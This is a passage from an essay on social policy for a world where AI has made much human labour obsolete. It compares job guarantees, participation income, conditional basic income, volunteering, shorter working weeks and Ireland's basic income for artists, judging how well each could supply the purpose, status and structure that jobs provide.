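Elster had another reason to expect poor results. According to Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common*, he thought a state could guarantee only fairly unskilled, labour-intensive, short-term work, and that such work would not satisfy people's desire to contribute to others' lives.

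Desmond admits that step 4 is partly guesswork, since few job guarantees exist to study. He relies on research into preferential hiring, where colleagues tend to assume that the people who benefited are less competent. The comparison is loose because people hired this way work beside others who won their places in open competition, while everyone at the Austrian social enterprise was hired by the same route.

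Desmond reports two replies from another philosopher, Gregory Kavka. The first is that a guaranteed job may bring less esteem than one won on merit, but surely brings more than having no job. The second is that people judge a worker mostly by what she does in the job; few patients, for example, ask how a nurse got her post. Arneson (1990) also defends guaranteed jobs against the claim that they cannot sustain self-respect, and adds that offering jobs instead of cash would deter "nonneedy bohemians", people who could support themselves but would rather not. That advantage would disappear with obsolescence, when nobody could support themselves by working.

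The Austrian results count against the strong version of Elster's objection. Participants knew the state had guaranteed their jobs, but they still felt more recognised by others. Elster was also too pessimistic about the work a state can offer, at least on a small scale, since many of these jobs were skilled and lasted for years.

However, the results do not refute the narrower claim that a job brings no self-respect if nobody values the product. Most of the Austrian jobs produced something that somebody wanted, such as vegetables from a public garden that anyone could pick for free. The gain in collective purpose, the measure closest to feeling useful, was also small enough to be due to chance. Kasy and Lehner asked participants how they felt but did not ask neighbours what they thought of the participants.

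The survey also asked people to place themselves on a ladder of social status, and the results fit neither side well. Those with guaranteed jobs placed themselves no higher than those still waiting, but both groups placed themselves higher than unemployed people in the comparison towns. The waiting group had only just started training and had produced nothing for anyone to value. Perhaps they already felt better because they no longer saw themselves as just unemployed, much as jobless Germans became more satisfied when they could call themselves retired. If so, part of the benefit of a guaranteed job comes from the label, which would lose its value if hardly anyone expected people to have jobs.

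Desmond wants to separate the work from the pay. He argues that people admire a contribution for what it does, not because someone paid for it, so a basic income together with a right to contribute would provide the same esteem at a lower cost. But he underestimates the importance of pay. Unpaid carers often get little recognition for essential work, and a wage is one way a society shows that it takes a task seriously. Pay also gets people to turn up when they don't feel like working.

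### What changes when a machine could do the task better?

If the participants in Gramatneusiedl had not tended the public garden, probably nobody would have. But if the village owned a robot that could weed it better at almost no cost, the gardener's work would no longer make much difference to the vegetables, and she and her neighbours would know that the robot stayed in the shed for her sake. That would make Elster's objection much harder to answer.

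The subsidy also becomes harder to justify. If a machine could do the café worker's job for free, her hour would add nothing to what customers receive. Her enjoyment would still be 3 and the burden of her effort 10, so the benefit to others would have to exceed 7, up from 3 before. If knowing that nobody needed the work reduced her enjoyment to 1, the benefit to others would have to exceed 9. If she made more mistakes than the machine, the benefit would have to make up for those as well.

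Benefits to others could still be that large if, for example, mass joblessness threatened to bring down a democracy. Keeping people occupied might then be worth a great deal, whatever they produced. But if the government gave this reason, it would be telling workers that it was paying them to prevent unrest, which would do little for their self-respect.

A ban on the robot would make the village depend on the gardener again. But her neighbours might not be grateful, since a law passed for her benefit would leave them with worse vegetables. Hiding the robot from her would be worse, because her self-respect would then depend on a deception that anyone could expose.

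People might still respect the gardener for her roses, as they respect chess players for their games. But they would be respecting her skill, which she could practise on a basic income without a guaranteed job.

If a government wants to keep providing jobs in which people are needed, its best choice is nostalgic jobs, which are those that people prefer a human to do even when a machine could do them better. Two of the Austrian participants worked for an association that uses animals in therapy for children, and others helped elderly residents with everyday tasks. An old man who lives alone may prefer a visitor who grew up in his village to a machine that makes better conversation. As long as he does, the visitor contributes something the machine cannot, though some people will probably come to prefer the machine.

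## Which policies aim at purpose and social role outside ordinary jobs?

An old man may prefer a visitor from his own village to a machine. A volunteer or a niece could visit him without being employed to do so, if she had the time and enough to live on. Some proposals would support roles like hers by paying a basic income on condition that people do something useful. Others would organise volunteering or share out the remaining jobs. Ireland already pays some artists to keep making art.

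### Payment in return for a contribution

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996). According to De Wispelaere and Stirton's *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007), he had come to sympathise with basic income but doubted that voters would support an unconditional payment. His version would have no means test, but recipients would have to take part in society in some approved way.

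His list of approved ways covered employees, the self-employed, people too ill or disabled to work, and unemployed people available for work. It also covered people in approved education or training, those doing approved voluntary work, and those caring for young, elderly or disabled dependants. Atkinson called this "a wider definition of social contribution". Almost twenty years later, Atkinson (2015) still recommended the payment, as an addition to existing social protection.

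Availability for work is on that list, and it would make the condition meaningless if labour became obsolete. Anyone who said she was available would qualify, and no employer would ever test her claim by offering her a job. To keep the condition meaningful, a government would have to remove that item, and millions of people would then need another way to qualify.

Daniel Susskind designed his conditional basic income for a world with less work. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that an unconditional payment solves the problem of distributing income but not the "contribution problem", which is people's need to feel that everyone gives something back. Under his proposal, people who could no longer contribute through a job would do unpaid activities that their community considers valuable. He said that about 15 million people in Britain volunteer regularly, half as many as do paid work,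 and that their efforts are worth an estimated £50 billion a year.

That comes to about £3,300 for each volunteer, far less than anyone could live on. Susskind's recipients would therefore not be earning their payment in the ordinary sense. The condition is meant to keep taxpayers and recipients on good terms. Susskind cites Elster's complaint that it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labour of others. That objection is strong while many people still have jobs, but it would be much weaker if machines did nearly all the work, because nobody would be living off anyone's labour.

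Jahoda's theory offers a different reason for attaching a condition to basic income, one that would still apply if human labour became obsolete. She thought hobbies and voluntary work lack the pressure to turn up, and a condition would restore some of it.

### One clerk under three schemes

Suppose a 54-year-old payroll clerk has lost her job to AI and now spends thirty hours a week caring for her father, who has dementia and lives with her.

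With an unconditional basic income, a woman caring for her father gets the same payment as everyone else, and nobody asks about him. If he moves into a nursing home and she takes up gardening, she still gets the payment. But it doesn't mark her care as a contribution, and she may not know what to say when a former colleague asks what she does now.

Under Atkinson's scheme, she qualifies as a carer and can give that as her answer. She also has to register, and perhaps prove that her father needs care and that she provides it. When he dies, she no longer qualifies as a carer. Unless the rules allow time for mourning, within weeks she has to enrol on a course, join a charity, or declare herself available for jobs that no longer exist.

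Under Susskind's scheme, what is expected of a woman caring for her father would depend heavily on where she lives. A town with many frail residents might give family care top priority. Another might decide that people owe something to those outside their own family and expect her to help at the food bank on Saturdays, when she would need someone to sit with her father.

### Who decides, and how would they know?

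Atkinson never wrote detailed rules. De Wispelaere and Stirton tried drafting some and found that each version failed in a different way.

| Draft rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten hours a week of paid work, volunteering for a charity, university or college study, or care for a parent, child or spouse | Easy to understand and apply | Leaves out care for a neighbour, and invites sham charities and undemanding courses |
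| Being "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity" | Matches the aim and is hard to exploit | Officials decide what it means, and may decide differently in similar cases |
| A detailed official list of approved activities | Precise and close to the aim | Too complicated for claimants to follow, and nobody can foresee every useful activity |

Even with a clear rule, officials would struggle to check who complied. Employers record who has a job and universities record who has enrolled, but nobody records who helps her father to the bathroom at night. Officials could visit the clerk at home, which is intrusive, or take her word for it, which would make cheating easy. They would also need penalties for people who didn't comply. In the American welfare programme for poor families, De Wispelaere and Stirton report, most penalties are for missing an appointment or filling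 in a form badly, and some families lose the whole payment. Someone caring for a father who wanders off at night is likely to miss appointments, and so could be penalised despite doing the care the rule requires.

They conclude that a participation income faces a trilemma. It cannot cover a wide range of activities, enforce its condition seriously and also stay cheap and unintrusive. A government has to give up one of these:

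1. If it stops enforcing the condition, the scheme becomes a basic income in all but name.
2. If it covers only activities that are easy to check, the scheme turns into workfare, meaning benefits for people who work, train or look for jobs. Many carers and volunteers then get nothing.
3. If it insists on both a broad condition and strict enforcement, it needs a large and intrusive bureaucracy.

Participation income appeals to people who want a basic income and to people who want recipients to do something in return. The philosopher Brian Barry guessed that the scheme's expense and intrusiveness would lead a government to abandon it or drop the condition. De Wispelaere and Stirton warn that a government might tighten the condition instead. They expect the alliance between the two groups to collapse once somebody has to write the rules, because the groups would choose different solutions to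 these problems.

Supporters of an unconditional payment also argue that the checking would achieve very little. The Citizen's Income Trust cites a calculation by Malcolm Torry that Atkinson's criteria would exclude only 1.2% of the British population, or about 800,000 people. But most adults qualify easily in that calculation because they have a job or another recognised status, such as being unemployed and available for work. If labour were obsolete, far more people would depend on the categories that are hardest to check.

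Pérez-Muñoz offers a good defence of the condition in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, arguing that a participation income could meet unmet social needs better than the voluntary efforts of people on a basic income. Many people might volunteer at a dog shelter, for instance, while nobody offers to help a confused old man wash. But to direct people towards neglected tasks, officials must decide which tasks those are, which gives them more power over recipients.

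A later article, also called *The Case for a Participation Income*, finds elements of such an income in existing Danish, Finnish, German and Dutch programmes for the unemployed. Those programmes show that officials can run such a scheme for a limited group they already supervise, but not that they could run one for most adults.

AI could now check records and forms much more cheaply than the caseworkers De Wispelaere and Stirton considered in 2007, but it would do less to reduce intrusion. A camera in the father's bedroom might cost less than an official's visit, but the clerk would probably prefer the visit. De Wispelaere and Stirton's case is therefore still strong for care at home, though weaker for organised volunteering, because a charity can record who came.

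### Should the state judge how people live?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that the effects of a participation income depend entirely on what counts as useful and who decides whether a person has done enough. He writes that the scheme could at worst be as oppressive as the most tyrannical labour exchange, and at best pay people for good things they would have done anyway.

Many liberals object to any such judgement because they think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Susskind replies that neutrality will become impossible if the market no longer provides enough jobs, because a government would favour people who value work if it created jobs and people who find meaning in family, politics or leisure if it didn't.

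Susskind distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. Strong neutrality requires policies to help different ways of life equally, and governments already breach it constantly, usually without meaning to. Weak neutrality only forbids governments from deliberately favoring one way of life. He expects them to abandon this too, because nobody can choose between a basic income and a job guarantee without some view of what makes a life good.

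In the interview with Fitch, he welcomes this. He wants a "meaning-creating" state that has leisure policies as well as labour policies, and notes that the British government already keeps major museums free and makes sure children can learn to swim.

Susskind's argument shows that no policy affects every way of life equally, but some policies put much more pressure on people than others. Someone who dislikes museums loses nothing by staying at home. But someone who can't sell her labour loses her only income if she refuses the activity her community has chosen. In the 1990s, most people who disliked Atkinson's list could have taken a job instead. A government could reduce the pressure by paying everyone enough to live on and adding a supplement for contributions, though the supplement would still need rules and somebody to apply them.

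### What can volunteering replace?

Making payments conditional on unpaid roles would do little for recipients themselves if those roles did not provide what jobs do. The evidence on volunteering looks encouraging at first. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers have more life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose, and better physical and cognitive health. The benefits appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two. They are larger for people who do a variety of activities and feel appreciated. Chan and colleagues infer that people may need far less organised activity than a full-time job provides.

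The low threshold is also a reason to doubt that volunteering itself explains the better health of volunteers. An hour a week at a charity shop seems too little to make a large difference to anyone's health, but the people who do it are well enough to leave the house, get on with others and have time to spare. Volunteers who fall ill stop volunteering, which makes those who continue look healthier still.

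Experiments can deal with this problem, but the early ones were disappointing. In *Is volunteering a public health intervention?*, Jenkinson and colleagues (2013) reviewed 40 papers. In studies that followed people over time, volunteers were less depressed, more satisfied with their lives, and 22% less likely to die during the study. The few experiments in the review, most of them small, did not confirm these benefits.

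Two other studies suggest that self-selection is not the whole explanation. After East Germany collapsed, many people lost their chance to volunteer because the organisations they helped had closed. *Is Volunteering Rewarding in Itself?* (Meier and Stutzer, 2008) found that these people became less satisfied with their lives than people whose volunteering had not changed. Many East Germans were also losing their jobs at the time, and it is hard to completely separate the effect of that from the effect of losing volunteer work.

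The other study is a randomised trial in Baltimore of Experience Corps, a civic service programme in which older people help young children at school for about 15 hours a week. Gruenewald and colleagues (2016) followed 702 applicants for two years. Those who got a place felt more strongly than those who did not that they were contributing to the next generation. The volunteers knew that people at a particular school were expecting them, much as the workers in the Rohingya camp knew that somebody wanted their results.

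Self-selection therefore probably explains much of the link between volunteering and better health and longer life, and less of the gain in purpose, though the exact shares are unknown. Everyone in the Baltimore trial had asked to take part, so its results are weak evidence about people who would volunteer only to keep their income. The trial also doesn't show what volunteering would do for a 30-year-old, who hasn't had a full career and may not feel that helping at a school entitles her to the respect that retired people get.

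Caring for family has more mixed effects, which depend heavily on the amount of care. Chan and colleagues report that grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who are the main carers have more stress and lower wellbeing. In both the United States and China, grandfathers feel this strain more than grandmothers. The clerk who provides thirty hours of care a week has plenty of purpose and activity but little company or rest. A scheme that paid more for longer hours could push carers to take on a harmful amount. Having someone take over two days a week might help her more than recognition would.

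Clubs, choirs and libraries are the cheapest option for a government, because it can fund a building and let people come if they like. Chan and colleagues cite research linking clubs and hobbies to less depression in old age, and the arts to better mental abilities. As with volunteering, the cause may run the other way, since depressed people drop out of clubs. People in Marienthal became apathetic even though they had a library and clubs. A choir whose members notice when someone is missing has a better chance of getting that person out of the house than a library that is merely open.

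### Sharing out the jobs that are left

Keynes's proposal for a fifteen-hour week would keep people in ordinary jobs but give each of them less work. This makes sense only if a part-time job provides most of the benefits of a full-time one. The best evidence that it does comes from *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), in which Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues followed more than 70,000 working-age people in the UK between 2009 and 2018.

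When people moved from unemployment or looking after a home into paid work of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. The German data on part-time work and minijobs show a similar pattern.

Following the same people over time removes some of the differences between those who work and those who don't, but people who were already recovering may have been more likely to take a small job. The people who worked eight hours a week also chose or accepted those jobs in a country where most jobs were much longer. Nobody knows whether one day of work a week would bring as much respect if the government divided work so that everybody had only that one day.

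In the largest trial of a four-day week, people who already had full-time jobs reported better well-being after their hours were cut. For *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 2,896 employees in six countries. Their 141 organisations cut hours without cutting pay for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, compared with employees at 12 companies that made no change. Those whose hours fell most gained most. The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones where a four-day week was easiest to introduce. Employees also had a reason to report improvements, because they knew good results would let them keep the extra day off.

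The trial did not test work sharing, though it is often cited in support of it. The organisations cut wasted time so that they could produce as much in four days as in five, and if that succeeds, they have no reason to hire anyone for the fifth day. Work sharing requires employers to need more staff when their existing staff work fewer hours.

Shorter hours can spread work among more people, but they help less as automation reduces the total hours needed, and not at all if it reduces them to zero. Suppose employers in a town need 16,000 hours of human work a week and 2,000 adults want jobs. A 40-hour week provides jobs for only 400 of them, while an eight-hour week provides jobs for all. If automation then cuts the need to 1,600 hours, there is enough work for only 200 eight-hour jobs, or 48 minutes a week for each of the 2,000 adults.

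Long before that point, the policy would run into practical limits. Employers would have to train and manage five people instead of one, which would give them another reason to buy a machine. Few patients would want a surgeon who operated one day a week. And someone working eight hours a week would earn a fifth of a full-time wage, so most people would need a basic income as well.

### Ireland's payments to artists

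Ireland has tested a payment for people in one recognised role, working in the arts. A taskforce on helping the arts recover from the pandemic recommended the payment, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot research scheme 2022-2026*. From August 2022 to February 2026, the state paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. About 1,000 others formed a control group, according to *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* by Baker (2026), a supporter of basic income.

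The government reports that recipients spent more time on their art and produced more of it, and were more satisfied with their lives and less anxious than artists without the payment. A cost-benefit analysis, summarised in the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million*, found that recipients' income from art rose by more than €500 a month on average, while their income from other work fell. The payment seems to have let people replace some of the work they did for money with work they identified with.

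The same analysis put the net cost at just under €72 million. Almost €80 million of the benefits came from improvements in wellbeing, and another €16.9 million came from audiences' enjoyment. The claim that the pilot paid for itself therefore depends on valuing better wellbeing at about €40,000 per recipient. That value may be reasonable, but the state does not receive it as money.

The pilot also can't show whether recipients benefited from the money or from the state's recognition of them as artists. In the German trial, money alone improved wellbeing, so it may explain most of the benefit in Ireland too. To find out, Ireland would have had to pay the same amount to people who weren't artists.

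In October 2025 the Irish government announced that it would make its Basic Income for the Arts programme permanent, though each artist will be paid for only three years. The programme will support 2,000 artists, then choose a different 2,000. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* require applicants to supply three approved proofs of their professional practice. Successful applicants must register as self-employed and file an annual tax form, and the state will audit their eligibility and publish their names, according to Visual Artists Ireland's *Department of Culture, Communications and Sport release guidelines*.

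More than 10,000 people applied for the artists' basic income before the deadline in May 2026. Officials approved 780 in mid-October and about 450 more in November, Loughlin (2026) reported in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’*. By 4 December, according to Baker, they had approved only 1,247. Of the applicants ruled ineligible, 166 had appealed and 150 had lost. The last places cannot be filled until the other 16 appeals are decided, so some artists will get nothing until 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding as appeals* (2026). Some rejected applicants complain that nobody explained the decision clearly. Casey (2026) reports in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* that the government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments, but it has not yet published its final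 report on the pilot.

This is roughly what De Wispelaere and Stirton would have predicted. Ireland chose a narrow group with documents to prove its status and still had months of delay and disputes over who belonged. A participation income would have to judge millions of people, many without documents. But part of the trouble in Ireland came from the limit of 2,000 places. Without it, officials could have started paying people as they approved them.

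The payment also rewards a role that people already have and does little to help anyone find a new one. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* bars amateur and aspiring artists from applying. The payroll clerk would get nothing if she took up painting after her father's death. An illustrator who had lost her clients to AI might struggle to prove she was still a professional.

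But the scheme's narrowness probably helped it politically. King’s College London's *Ireland’s basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help* argues that the scheme won broad support because the lockdowns had reminded people how much they valued the arts. In Finland, by contrast, support for a general basic income dropped sharply when people heard how much taxes would have to rise. Payroll clerks mostly lack the public affection that artists have, so a payment that depends on it would leave them out.

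### Which benefits could each policy supply?

Nobody has compared these policies directly, so the table combines the evidence on each with some inference. It uses Jahoda's five latent benefits and assumes that each policy works as intended.

| Policy | Time structure | Social contact | Collective purpose | Status | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional basic income | Left to the person | Easier to afford | Left to the person | Little | Left to the person |
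| Participation income for care at home | Strong, often too strong | Weak | Strong | Some, if neighbours respect carers | Strong |
| Conditional basic income for community service | A few fixed hours | Good | Good, if somebody wants the result | Uncertain | Moderate |
| Voluntary civic service | A few fixed hours | Good | Good | Some, best for retired people | Moderate |
| Eight-hour jobs | One day a week | Good | Good | Good, while jobs still bring respect | One day a week |
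| Irish payment to artists | Set by the artist | Varies with the art | Good for many | Good, for those whom officials accept | Strong |

Social contact is strongest where an organisation brings people together at a fixed time. A care payment recognises the clerk's care for her father but leaves her alone in the house with him, so she would also need a carers' group and someone to sit with him while she attends.

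Status is the hardest benefit to supply. Eight-hour jobs provide it because employment is respected, and payments to artists provide it because their profession is, so these policies could not give status to everyone if jobs disappeared. A conditional payment might even lower the status of people who do community service. If most people came to see such service as what the jobless do for their money, strangers might assume that a woman who had run the food bank for years out of conviction was there because she had to be.
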